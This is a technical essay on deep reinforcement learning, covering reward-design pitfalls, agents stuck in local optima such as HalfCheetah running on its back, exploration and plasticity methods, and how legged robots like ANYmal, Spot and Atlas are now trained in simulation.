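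The agent spends 200 steps on a 4-by-4 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. A reward function for the task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

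Even here, a reward could suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and scored the agents by how long they went without hunger. The ranking of the rewards in one setting was a poor predictor of their ranking in the next. A researcher who adjusts a reward until one algorithm does well may therefore handicap every other algorithm in the comparison, as an unsuitable network size handicapped PPO.

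They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its hyperparameters and a reward, and to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 68% fitted their reward too closely to their own algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. The experts usually used the reward to rate how good each situation was, but the agent maximises the total reward.

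Rewards that rank states in a sensible order can still favor the wrong behavior. In a made-up example, an agent gets −1 when it is hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 whenever it has just eaten. The food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart. An agent that eats until it is thirsty and then walks back to drink spends over a third of its time hungry and thirsty, and averages about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays by the water and never eats averages about 0.36.

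Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking a reward before training. A person who knows the task ranks some examples of behaviour, and a program ranks the same examples by their return. The score compares the two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

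In the driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten therefore averages 4, so the reward ranks reckless driving above staying parked, while most people would rank them the other way. The reward matches people's rankings on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

In a test of the score, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 93% when they also saw the scores, and to 95% with a chart comparing the rankings.

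The test was easier than real reward design. The practitioners picked from rewards that other people had written, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it had none of the mistakes a person might make. The score can also miss faults that appear only in behaviour nobody thought to rank. For example, a ranking with no tipped bricks would not have revealed the flaw in Popov's height measure.

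### Letting a program write the reward

One way to avoid writing a formula is to learn the reward from people's choices between video clips, which is the method Rahtz spent eight months reproducing. Another is to have a language model write the formula. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, automates the trial and error that most of Booth's experts did by hand:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
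2. The system trains one agent with each reward.
3. It measures how well each agent does the task and keeps the best reward.
4. It reports to the language model how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model writes improved versions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight rewards. The agent trained with the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained with the worst never succeeded.

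This changes the dilemma because the true measure of success can be sparse. The system uses it to choose between rewards, and the agents never train on it. But someone still has to supply a measure, and some methods look for substitutes. In RDA, a 2026 method, a model that can interpret images rates frames from a video of the agent. In the original version of REvolve, people compare videos. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks whether the reward scores recorded successes above recorded failures, which is close to the test that Muslimani and colleagues propose.

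*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Every method except CARD trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, which chose among rewards using the benchmark's score instead of human judgments, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

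The researchers then switched 30 features of the methods on and off, and only four clearly helped: summarising the feedback, choosing rewards by task success, showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation, and keeping the version of the agent from the point in training when its own reward was highest, instead of the final version. Two new methods they built mostly from simple features ranked first and second overall.

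Later rounds of writing brought diminishing gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly changed the weights. This resembles the coefficient tuning that Irpan disliked, although the language model now does it. The rewards also didn't become more like the benchmark's hand-written ones. That similarity hardly predicted how well the agent did, so quite different formulas can train good agents.

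The team also checked whether agents with high scores behaved as intended. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether each agent had done the task and whether it had moved naturally. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated human-like robot, 70 of the 73 ratings for naturalness were zero. Nine of the 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The team also wrote two simple programs by hand that earned comparable rewards, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking on the spot.

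Two of the paper's own researchers did the rating, and the study covered only robot control, with one language model writing the rewards. The hopping program is stronger evidence than the ratings because it shows directly that the benchmark's reward for walking doesn't require walking. A language model that uses that score to search for rewards can end up with the same fault, just as a person would.

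Videos can also fail to show what matters. On Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, people's ratings of success agreed only weakly with the benchmark's scores. One agent meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well on the main reward but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving any model that judges videos the measurements that the videos don't show, such as speed. For the scratching task, the missing measurement would be the force on the arm.

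## A simulated cheetah that ran on its back

An agent can also behave absurdly even when its reward favours the right behaviour. Irpan's main example is a video of an agent learning HalfCheetah with NAF, the algorithm that took him six weeks to reproduce. The agent earns reward for forward speed, but instead of running, it flips onto its back and pushes itself along.

Irpan described how he thought this had happened:

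1. While moving at random, the agent found that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward every time.
3. It then found that one burst of force during the fall produced a backflip, which earned a little more.
4. It practised the backflip until that became a habit too.
5. Once it was on its back, learning to push itself along was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

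He called this his "best guess", and the rules of the task make it plausible. An episode ends when a Hopper or Walker falls, so it earns no more reward. HalfCheetah always runs for 1,000 steps, so a cheetah on its back can keep collecting reward. The agent also receives only 17 numbers describing its positions, angles and speeds, none of which indicates that one posture is better than another.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert et al., 2017) describes the same failure with DDPG. It compares agents trained for a million steps with four kinds of exploration: no noise, independent noise on each action, noise that drifts smoothly from one action to the next, and noise on the weights of the network. With the first three, the agents soon learned to flip onto their backs and "wiggle" forward, and they never got beyond this. The agents with noisy weights started the same way but then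 abandoned it and earned significantly higher returns.

All four groups trained on the same reward, so the higher returns show that it favoured another way of moving, which the search had failed to find. If the upside-down gait had been the fastest, the reward would have been at fault. Irpan doesn't give his agent's return, but its gait was also a search failure if his cheetah was about as slow as theirs.

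### Spinning, standing and flailing

Irpan's other video shows Reacher, an arm with two segments that has to bring its tip to a target. The reward depends on the distance between the tip and the target, with a small penalty for effort. In the failed run, the arm spins very fast. The network's random starting weights happened to produce very large positive or negative outputs, so most actions applied the maximum torque the motors allow. The agent would have had to brake for several steps in a row to find a better behavior, and in this run it never did.

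Small exploration noise hardly changes the motor command when the network's outputs are far outside the motor's range. If a motor accepts values from −1 to 1 and the network outputs 5, noise of 0.2 gives 4.8 or 5.2, and the program cuts both to 1. A spinning arm passes the target only briefly and incurs nearly the full effort penalty, so stopping at the target would give a higher reward. Starting the policy's last layer with very small weights, as Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend, would be a simple precaution against such large outputs.

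DDPG's Hopper agents got stuck collecting the bonus for staying upright because an agent that hops but falls too soon gets less total reward than one that stands still. An agent that hops at 2 metres per second gets a reward of about 3 per step, so it has to stay up for more than 333 steps to beat one that stands still for 1,000. Henderson and colleagues point out that in an unstable task like this, DDPG's exploration noise can cause sudden falls. Much of the agent's experience of moving therefore ends in a fall, which makes it hard to learn the value of moving.

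The swimmers that curl up and flail have healthy-looking learning curves but earn only about 130. TRPO averaged 214 under the same reward, so their training failed to find a better policy too. PPO averaged 107, with a 95% interval from 101 to 118, while TRPO's interval ran from 141 to 287. PPO's narrow interval isn't necessarily a sign of reliability, since every run could have got stuck in much the same place.

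### The agent that left the room

Irpan heard from a colleague about an agent that learned to walk out of a room as soon as it could. This case is harder to classify, though he lists it among the badly defined rewards because the designer had set no penalty for leaving. He gives no figures, but an example could have a reward of -0.1 for each step, a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, and a limit of 100 steps per episode.

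| What the agent does | Calculation | Return | Return if leaving also costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 2 steps | −0.1 × 2 | −0.2 | −10.2 |
| Wanders and finds the goal 5% of the time | 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Walks straight to the goal in 20 steps | 10 − 0.1 × 20 | +8 | +8 |

The figure for wandering is slightly too low because successful attempts end early. With these numbers, walking to the goal earns the most, so the search failed to find the best behavior. Walking also earns the most for any other goal the agent can reach within the limit, since even a 99-step route earns 0.1.

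But an untrained agent can't walk straight to the goal. If it stays in the room, it wanders, which loses nearly 50 times as much reward as leaving. Suppose successful attempts take 50 steps on average, so that each success earns 5 and each failure loses 10. Staying is then better than leaving only if the agent succeeds more than 65% of the time.

The original reward already ranked the intended behaviour first, so the problem is better described as a failed search. Irpan's classification is still understandable, since the missing penalty created the local optimum and adding one is the simplest fix. The last column shows that a penalty of 10 makes leaving slightly worse than wandering, which would keep the agent in the room, where it might come across the goal.

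Irpan would be right with other figures. If training discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving earns a higher return than walking to the goal whenever the goal is 72 or more steps away, so a better search would only find the exit sooner.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, studied a similar trap in a version of Mountain Car, a task on which DDPG failed. The car gains 100 for reaching the flag and loses $0.1a^2$ at each step for an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1. At full power, it would score 80 if it reached the flag in 200 steps, but −100 if it ran for all 1,000 steps without reaching it. A parked car scores 0. Until the car first reaches the flag, it scores better by pushing less, and if it pushes too little it will never get there.

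### Why more practice doesn't help

More training doesn't fix these agents because they learn from data their own policies produce. A cheetah that always ends up on its back collects many examples of wriggling and hardly any of running. Irpan describes the resulting dilemma, in which an agent that explores too much gets useless data and learns nothing, while one that explores too little keeps doing whatever it tried first.

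In PPO and TRPO the exploration itself can also shrink. For continuous actions, the policy usually outputs an average action $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the agent draws each action from the bell curve they define. After an action $a$ with advantage $A$, the policy gradient changes $\sigma$ in proportion to

$$A\,\frac{(a-\mu)^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^3}$$

The fraction is positive for unusual actions, those more than $\sigma$ from the average. If an unusual action is worse than expected, $A$ is negative and the spread shrinks. Once a cheetah wriggles well on its back, most unusual actions interrupt the movement, so the spread keeps shrinking.

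A small drop in the spread greatly changes what the agent tries. Suppose the cheetah can get up only if one motor pushes at least 1 unit harder than usual. With a spread of 0.5, this happens by chance about once in 44 steps, and with a spread of 0.2, about once in 3.5 million. Getting up probably takes several such pushes in a row.

DDPG's noise doesn't shrink like this, because the programmer sets its size. But it only varies the actions of the current policy, so it also has difficulty producing a long, coordinated movement. Irpan suspected that an agent without early successes ends up learning nothing, as it becomes "more confident that any deviation it tries will fail".

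### Trying a different policy for a whole episode

Plappert's remedy was to vary the policy itself. At the start of each episode, the program adds random numbers to the network's weights and keeps them fixed until the episode ends:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The agent then reacts the same way whenever it meets the same state, whereas with ordinary noise it would react differently each time. It therefore tries out one consistent variation for a whole episode. The program stores what happens and uses it to train the original network.

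It is hard to know how much noise to add to the weights, because a change that is harmless early in training may wreck the policy later. Plappert and colleagues therefore measure the distance $d$ between the actions of the altered and the original policy, and adjust the noise to keep it near a chosen limit $\delta$:

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\sigma_k & \text{if } d \le \delta \\ \sigma_k/\alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

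where $\alpha$ is slightly above 1.

Plappert and colleagues tested noisy weights on a row of states. The agent starts next to the left end, where the reward is 0.001, and the reward at the right end is 1. In a row of 20 states, the right end is 18 moves away, and an agent that tosses a coin for each move goes right 18 times in succession about once in 262,000 attempts. A network whose altered weights happen to favor going right in every state gets there in one episode. Agents with noisy weights solved much longer rows than agents with random actions. Plappert and colleagues point out that the problem is very simple, because the best move is the same in every state.

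The effect on standard tasks was smaller. Noisy weights often did better than random actions on 21 Atari games, especially those that reward consistent play, such as Enduro, but made no real progress on very hard games like Montezuma's Revenge. HalfCheetah was something of an exception even in 2017, since DDPG learned good policies on most of the other simulated robot tasks even without noise. Plappert and colleagues attribute DDPG's success on those tasks to well-shaped rewards.

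*GEP-PG* goes further and separates exploring from learning. It works in two stages:

1. The program tries some random policies and records what each one does, described by a few features that the researcher has chosen.
2. It picks a random target among the possible outcomes, finds the recorded policy that came closest, changes it slightly and tries the result. It repeats this many times, ignoring the reward.
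3. It loads all the experience into DDPG's replay memory, and DDPG learns from it in the usual way.

The first two steps make up the exploration stage. The program doesn't use the reward while exploring, so an energy penalty can't discourage it from pushing the car. Colas and colleagues ran each method with 20 seeds, and theirs beat the best version of DDPG on both Mountain Car and HalfCheetah. However, someone has to choose the features that distinguish outcomes, and a poor choice could leave the useful behaviour unexplored.

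### Bonuses for randomness and novelty

SAC opposes the shrinking spread by adding a bonus to the reward. The agent maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Narrowing a bell curve's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the entropy by about 0.92 per motor. With the cheetah's six motors and $\alpha = 0.1$, this reduces the bonus by about 0.55 per step, so the agent benefits from narrowing its actions only if doing so raises the reward by more than that. The usual implementation adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep the entropy near a target.

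The entropy bonus keeps an agent trying different actions, but those actions still vary around its current behavior. Its effect is also hard to isolate. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, SAC's runs generally varied less than PPO's across 59 tasks. But SAC also learns from old experience, and its runs were a tenth as long, so the difference can't be attributed to entropy alone. Hussing and colleagues tested the effect of randomness more directly, and their method roughly halved the variance of returns.

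Other methods add an intrinsic reward, which the program generates itself when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. One example, VIME's curiosity bonus, helped a great deal on a sparse-reward version of HalfCheetah, although about a quarter of the runs still failed. Colas and colleagues object that such methods are complicated, need a lot of computing, and reward new states without considering which actions the agent has tried there. Irpan notes that many of these ideas date from the 1980s or earlier and that, as far as he knew, none helped in every environment.

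He also mentions Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for tasks where the goal can change between attempts. If an agent aims for one corner of a room and ends up in another, the program also stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second corner, so the agent can learn even if it has never reached its real goal. The method doesn't help the cheetah, which already gets plenty of reward and has no particular place to reach.

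### Harder ground

A designer can also change the environment so that the bad habit earns little reward. This is one way to understand the parkour agents that Heess and colleagues trained on obstacle courses at DeepMind in 2017. A body sliding on its back can earn reward on flat ground, but it can't clear a hurdle or jump a gap, so on an obstacle course the agent gains more by getting up.

Irpan was surprised that reinforcement learning could produce the agents' running gaits at all, but the gaits alone don't show how many of those agents would have got stuck on flat ground. An obstacle that comes too early can also trap an agent that can't yet move, leaving it with almost no reward. Raising the difficulty gradually avoids this, but the designer still needs a simulator that can produce many different courses.

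### Early experience and networks that stop learning

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described agents that overfit to their earliest experience, collected while the policy is still bad, and then learn less from later experience. Their remedy was to replace the network's weights with new random ones from time to time and train again from the saved replay memory.

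Researchers call a network's ability to go on learning its plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with a short exercise. They take the network's current outputs, shift each one by a random amount, and train the network for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the error that this removes:

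$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

The shifts are sines of random angles, and the average square of a sine is 0.5, so the error always starts at about 0.5. A network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8, and one that can't reduce it has a plasticity of 0.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a running two-legged walker. They added random noise to the observations or the actions, because real sensors and motors are imprecise. They compared ordinary SAC with versions that used layer normalisation, a reset every 200,000 steps, or both, with five seeds each.

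Resets raised the final return on the two harder tasks but not on the two-legged walker. Their advantage grew as the observations became noisier, although at the highest noise level all four versions did about equally well on the humanoid. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made them less effective at every level of observation noise. When the actions were noisy, the versions with resets still beat ordinary SAC, but their lead didn't grow.

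The timing partly supports Nikishin's explanation, since networks lost most plasticity early in training and lost less after each successive reset. But in the hardest case, the four-legged robot with very noisy observations, more of the damage came from ordinary SAC's estimates of future reward, which grew out of control, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping these estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early experience. Three tasks and five seeds are reasonable evidence about SAC under noise, but not about deep reinforcement learning in general.

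The experiments also don't test whether resets free an agent from a bad gait. A reset erases the network's learned behavior, so the agent may briefly try quite different movements. But if a cheetah has always run on its back, its replay memory contains almost nothing else, so the new network may well relearn the old gait. Bordne and Biedenkapp say researchers still need to study exploration together with plasticity.

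### Do current agents still get stuck?

Two-peaked results still occur. Tanaka and Mahmood, for example, found a cluster of failed PPO runs on their pendulum task. On another task, where a two-legged body only has to stand up, PPO's runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. The runs of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 were close together on that task, so the spread doesn't depend on the task alone.

A low score could mean that a run was learning slowly rather than stuck. Tanaka and Mahmood also scored the runs on only their last 100,000 steps. If most weak runs were just slow, the gap between good and bad runs should be narrower at the end.

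| Algorithm | Gap over the whole run (% of maximum) | Gap over the last 100,000 steps (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29 | 33 |
| SAC | 20 | 25 |
| TD-MPC | 12 | 11 |
| TD-MPC2 | 18 | 17 |

The gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, averaged over 21 tasks, widened for PPO and SAC and hardly changed for the other two algorithms, so the weak runs had mostly not caught up when training stopped. Some might have caught up with more time, but that doesn't help someone who can only train for a fixed amount.

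Irpan thought that some local optima would be good enough. People are not perfect at anything, he argued, so an agent only has to find a solution better than the human baseline. That standard may well allow a slightly awkward gait that wins races, but not a pendulum that hardly ever gets upright.

It is less clear whether current agents still run on their backs. Tanaka and Mahmood report returns and don't describe gaits. The unnatural humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* aren't evidence either way. The best of them earned most of the available reward, so the problem there was the reward. HalfCheetah's reward still has no term for posture, and falling over still doesn't end the episode, so an agent can get stuck running on its back. Counting the cases would be easy, since the body's angle is one of the 17 numbers the agent observes.

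## Legged robots since 2018: the complaints tested in practice

In his 2018 essay, Irpan wrote that the robotics company Boston Dynamics did not use reinforcement learning, though several people he had talked to assumed it did. The company's papers described classical methods, in which a program calculates the motor commands from equations for the robot's motion. Irpan added that these methods work pretty well when people apply them correctly.

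Boston Dynamics now uses reinforcement learning to train its humanoid robot Atlas and has added a learned policy to the software of its four-legged robot Spot. Legged robots are a good test of the complaints of 2017 and 2018 because a policy that works only in a simulator or with a lucky random seed will make a real robot fall.

In December 2018, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that using deep reinforcement learning on real robots was "exceptionally difficult". They blamed the amount of experience it needed and its sensitivity to hyperparameters, since trying out settings on a legged robot can damage it. They developed an algorithm that needed little experience and little tuning, and used it to teach a real Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk. Most developers have since trained legged robots in simulation instead, where falls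 do no damage.

### Tessler's claims of 2020

In his reply to Irpan two years later, Tessler explained that when he said deep reinforcement learning worked, he meant only that its instability was no longer a major problem. With earlier algorithms, some random seeds succeeded while many failed completely. He thought better algorithms and training on huge numbers of simulations at once had solved this.

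He was right about the simulations. New algorithms contributed less, since developers of walking robots mostly kept using PPO, which dates from 2017. Tanaka and Mahmood's failed pendulum runs showed in 2026 that his claim about seeds was too optimistic as a general statement.

Tessler also cited methods that were better at escaping local optima, but researchers who train robot hands and arms still complain that training gets stuck. His example of a robust agent, OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, has held up better, because most developers of walking robots now train as OpenAI did, in a simulator with randomly varied physics.

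Tessler's own objection to using a discount factor of 0.99 everywhere out of habit has also lasted. The discount determines how far ahead an agent effectively plans, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for 0.99. When he trained TD3, the successor of DDPG, with different discounts, 0.99 was best on Hopper, where higher values made training unstable, but Swimmer needed a longer horizon. Five years later, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, still had to choose the discount by task, using 0.97 (about 33 steps) for walking and 0.99 for copying human dances.

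He also showed that TD3, which other researchers had reported as failing completely on the Humanoid task, could compete with the best algorithms after a little tuning. Seo and colleagues at Amazon train real humanoid robots with two algorithms, one of which is a faster version of TD3.

### Thirty-four days of walking in twenty minutes

Most current training methods for walking robots resemble the one described by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground. Earlier simulators ran on ordinary processors and had to keep copying data to the graphics processor that trained the network. Rudin and colleagues used a simulator that runs on the graphics processor itself, so one machine could simulate thousands of robots at once. The training loop is ordinary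 PPO:

1. Each of 4,096 simulated robots acts for 24 steps, about half a second, which gives 98,304 samples.
2. PPO splits the samples into four parts and goes through them five times, making 20 adjustments to the network.
3. The robots carry on from where they were. Any robot whose body has hit the ground starts again, and so does any that has been walking for 20 seconds.
4. The program repeats this 1,500 times.

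The training totaled 147 million steps, or 34 days of walking, and took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Earlier projects that taught robots to walk on difficult ground had needed between 12 and 120 hours of training. The agent still needed about ten times the 83 hours of practice that Irpan had complained about on Atari. Sample efficiency didn't improve in this application, but it stopped mattering because experience could be generated so quickly.

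Adding more robots doesn't help indefinitely. If the number of samples per update is fixed, adding robots means each one takes fewer steps per update, and the agent learned badly when the robots took fewer than about 25 steps in a row. Between 2,048 and 4,096 robots gave the best balance of speed and quality.

Rudin and colleagues also addressed a problem from 2017. Henderson's PPO agents had failed with a larger network because the policy changed too much at each update. The ANYmal program adjusts the learning rate according to the size of that change. It divides the rate by 1.5 if an update changes the policy by more than twice a target KL divergence of 0.01, and multiplies it by 1.5 if the change is less than half the target.

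The other change concerns the 20-second limit. Like most of the value networks that Tucker and colleagues had criticised, the critic isn't given the time remaining, so it counts the sudden stop as lost reward. To correct for this, the program adds the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have earned if it had kept walking. This raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%, but popular PPO codebases of the time, including Stable-Baselines, left it out.

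The ground gets harder as the robots improve. Each robot starts on an easy version of one kind of terrain, such as stairs with 5-centimetre steps. If it walks off the edge of its 8-metre square, its next square is harder, with steps of up to 20 centimetres. If it covers less than half the distance it should have, the next square is easier. Robots that complete the hardest level go back to a random one so that they don't forget how to handle the others. Rudin and colleagues found it essential to start with easier ground. Heess and colleagues had already used obstacle courses in 2017, but Rudin's method matches the ground to each robot's current ability without anyone having to plan the progression.

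### Getting out of the simulator

A policy trained in only one simulated world may depend on details that are wrong in the real one. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated physics during training. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains that if a policy can cope with a wide enough range of simulated worlds, the real one will hopefully fall within that range.

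For ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues varied ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds, changing their speed by up to 1 metre per second. The robot's motors have springs that are hard to model, so a second neural network, trained to imitate the real motors, supplied the torques.

In simulation, Rudin and colleagues' policy climbed 20-centimetre steps with a success rate of nearly 100%. The real robot also went up and down stairs, but they had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second. It mapped the ground with a laser scanner, and errors in the map made the robot less reliable, mainly at high speeds.

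Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, work out what randomisation can and can't cover. In simplified form, the simulator solves

$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{random}}$$

where $q$ is the list of joint angles, $M$ is the robot's inertia, $C$ and $G$ are the effects of its motion and of gravity, and the $\tau$ terms are torques at the joints. Changing the robot's mass or the friction has the same effect as adding an extra torque, $\tau_{\text{random}}$. The policy can only be expected to work on the real robot if the difference between simulator and reality is one of the extra torques that randomisation can produce. Some effects, such as friction that changes with a motor's speed or the hysteresis of its gears, may not be in the simulator at all, so no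 setting reproduces them.

Cha and colleagues therefore used a small neural network to generate the extra torques, with new random weights for each episode. The network exposes the policy to a wider variety of errors without imitating any real motor. Policies trained this way walked on TOCABI, a 180-centimetre, 100-kilogram humanoid, without further training. They also tolerated conditions absent from training better than policies trained with ordinary randomisation.

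### The reward for walking

The ANYmal reward is a weighted sum of nine terms, a typical number. An asterisk marks a commanded value, and $\phi(x) = \exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2/0.25)$ is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The program multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, so the weights in the table are per second of walking.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
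| Matching the commanded speed | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 |
| Bouncing up and down | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Joint speeds and accelerations | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2 - \lVert\dot q\rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
| Motor torques | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
| Sudden changes in the commanded joint angles | $-\lVert\dot q^*\rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
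| Collisions of knees, shanks or feet | $-n_{\text{collisions}}$ | 0.001 |
| Long steps (time each foot spends in the air) | $\sum_f (t_f - 0.5)$ | 2 |

Only the first two terms describe the task. Most of the others protect the motors and smooth the movement, and Rudin and colleagues added the last one because longer steps look better.

The reward weights matter even in simple cases. If the command is 0.5 metres per second and the robot stands still, it earns $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, of the possible 1 per second for speed, so walking can add at most 0.63. Leaving aside the term for long steps, if the extra penalties for torque, bouncing and jerkiness when walking exceed that, standing still is the best policy under the reward, and more training won't get the robot moving. Twelve joints each exerting 40 newton-metres would already incur a penalty of 0.38 per second.

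Rudin and colleagues had to tune the reward weights by hand. Their robots always learned to trot, but some dragged a leg or held the body much too high or too low. Changing the weights fixed this, so the problem was probably the reward rather than the search. The same weights worked on an older ANYmal and on one with an arm attached. The much lighter Unitree A1 needed smaller torque penalties, and the two-legged Cassie walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

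Reward functions for humanoid robots had often grown to more than 20 terms when Seo and colleagues wrote one with fewer than ten. Theirs rewards the robot for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet to a set height and staying up, and penalises crossed feet, a leaning torso, extreme joint angles and jerky commands. The same terms worked on two makes of humanoid with three algorithms. Designers still have to know what a good gait looks like, but they have fewer coefficients to adjust.

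Another way to reduce reward design is to give the robot a movement to copy. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* (Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi) describes how Boston Dynamics taught Atlas to lift a small fridge in 2026. The team started with a simple animation of the movement and rewarded Atlas for staying close to it and for holding the fridge in the right position. The animation supplies most of what a designer would otherwise have to express in penalties, so much of the manual work shifts from writing the reward formula to making the animation.

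### What the manufacturers use

Boston Dynamics began with the part of Spot's software that gave its engineers the most trouble. Spot's older controller relied on model predictive control, the method that Irpan had praised in the work of Tassa and colleagues. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, the controller scored dozens of possible plans for the next steps in less than a millisecond and carried out the best. Spot typically walked for hundreds of hours between falls, but computing so many plans used a lot of power, and a change to the scoring that prevented one kind of fall could cause others.

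Boston Dynamics now uses a learned policy for the part of Spot's control strategy that was hard to program, and a single predictive controller does the rest. The policy trained on more than a million simulations with varied stairs, roughness and friction. Engineers then ran it on a fleet of test robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week, and recreated their falls in the simulator to train it further. Boston Dynamics says that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery floors, but doesn't publish a new figure for the time between falls.

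Researchers have also replaced Spot's standard controller entirely. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes policies that ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the standard controller's top speed. Before training, a search program adjusted the simulator's unknown parameters until simulated and real measurements matched. NVIDIA, which makes the simulator and so has an interest in promoting it, reports training a walking policy for Spot in about four hours on one graphics processor and running it on the real robot. This is further evidence that the training takes little computation.

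Atlas depends more on learning. The RAI Institute, a research centre that works with Boston Dynamics, reports in *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) that each of the robot's manoeuvres took about 150 million simulator runs, and that the policies then worked on the real robot without more training. To learn to handle a fridge, Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours, at least a thousand times as long as ANYmal's 34 days. The simulated loads weighed 50 to 70 pounds, but the robot managed a fridge that weighed more than 100 pounds with its contents, which shifted as it moved.

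In November 2026 Boston Dynamics showed Atlas on wheels instead of feet. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that the robot landed a full spin on its first attempt. Andy Wu, an engineer on the project, was pleasantly surprised that training had found a way to roll on the wheels during a sideways dash. Here it helped that the agent could do something its designer hadn't thought of. But the evidence is a company video, and we can't tell much from one success about how often the jump would fail. The company has no plans to sell the wheeled version.

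### Seeds and bad gaits

Irpan had complained that instability slowed research, since a researcher had to run every setting with five different seeds. ANYmal's runs take 20 minutes, so testing 20 settings with five seeds each takes about 33 hours on one graphics processor. Rudin and colleagues could therefore run each setting they compared five times.

Policies still vary with the random seed. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, train several seeds of each robot-arm policy because they behave differently, and choose one before moving to the real robot. Irpan's finance company used the same strategy, but here the trial takes place in a simulator, where a bad policy does no damage. Simulation doesn't reveal every difference, however. When Cha and colleagues tried three seeds on the real TOCABI, some methods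 gave inconsistent results across seeds.

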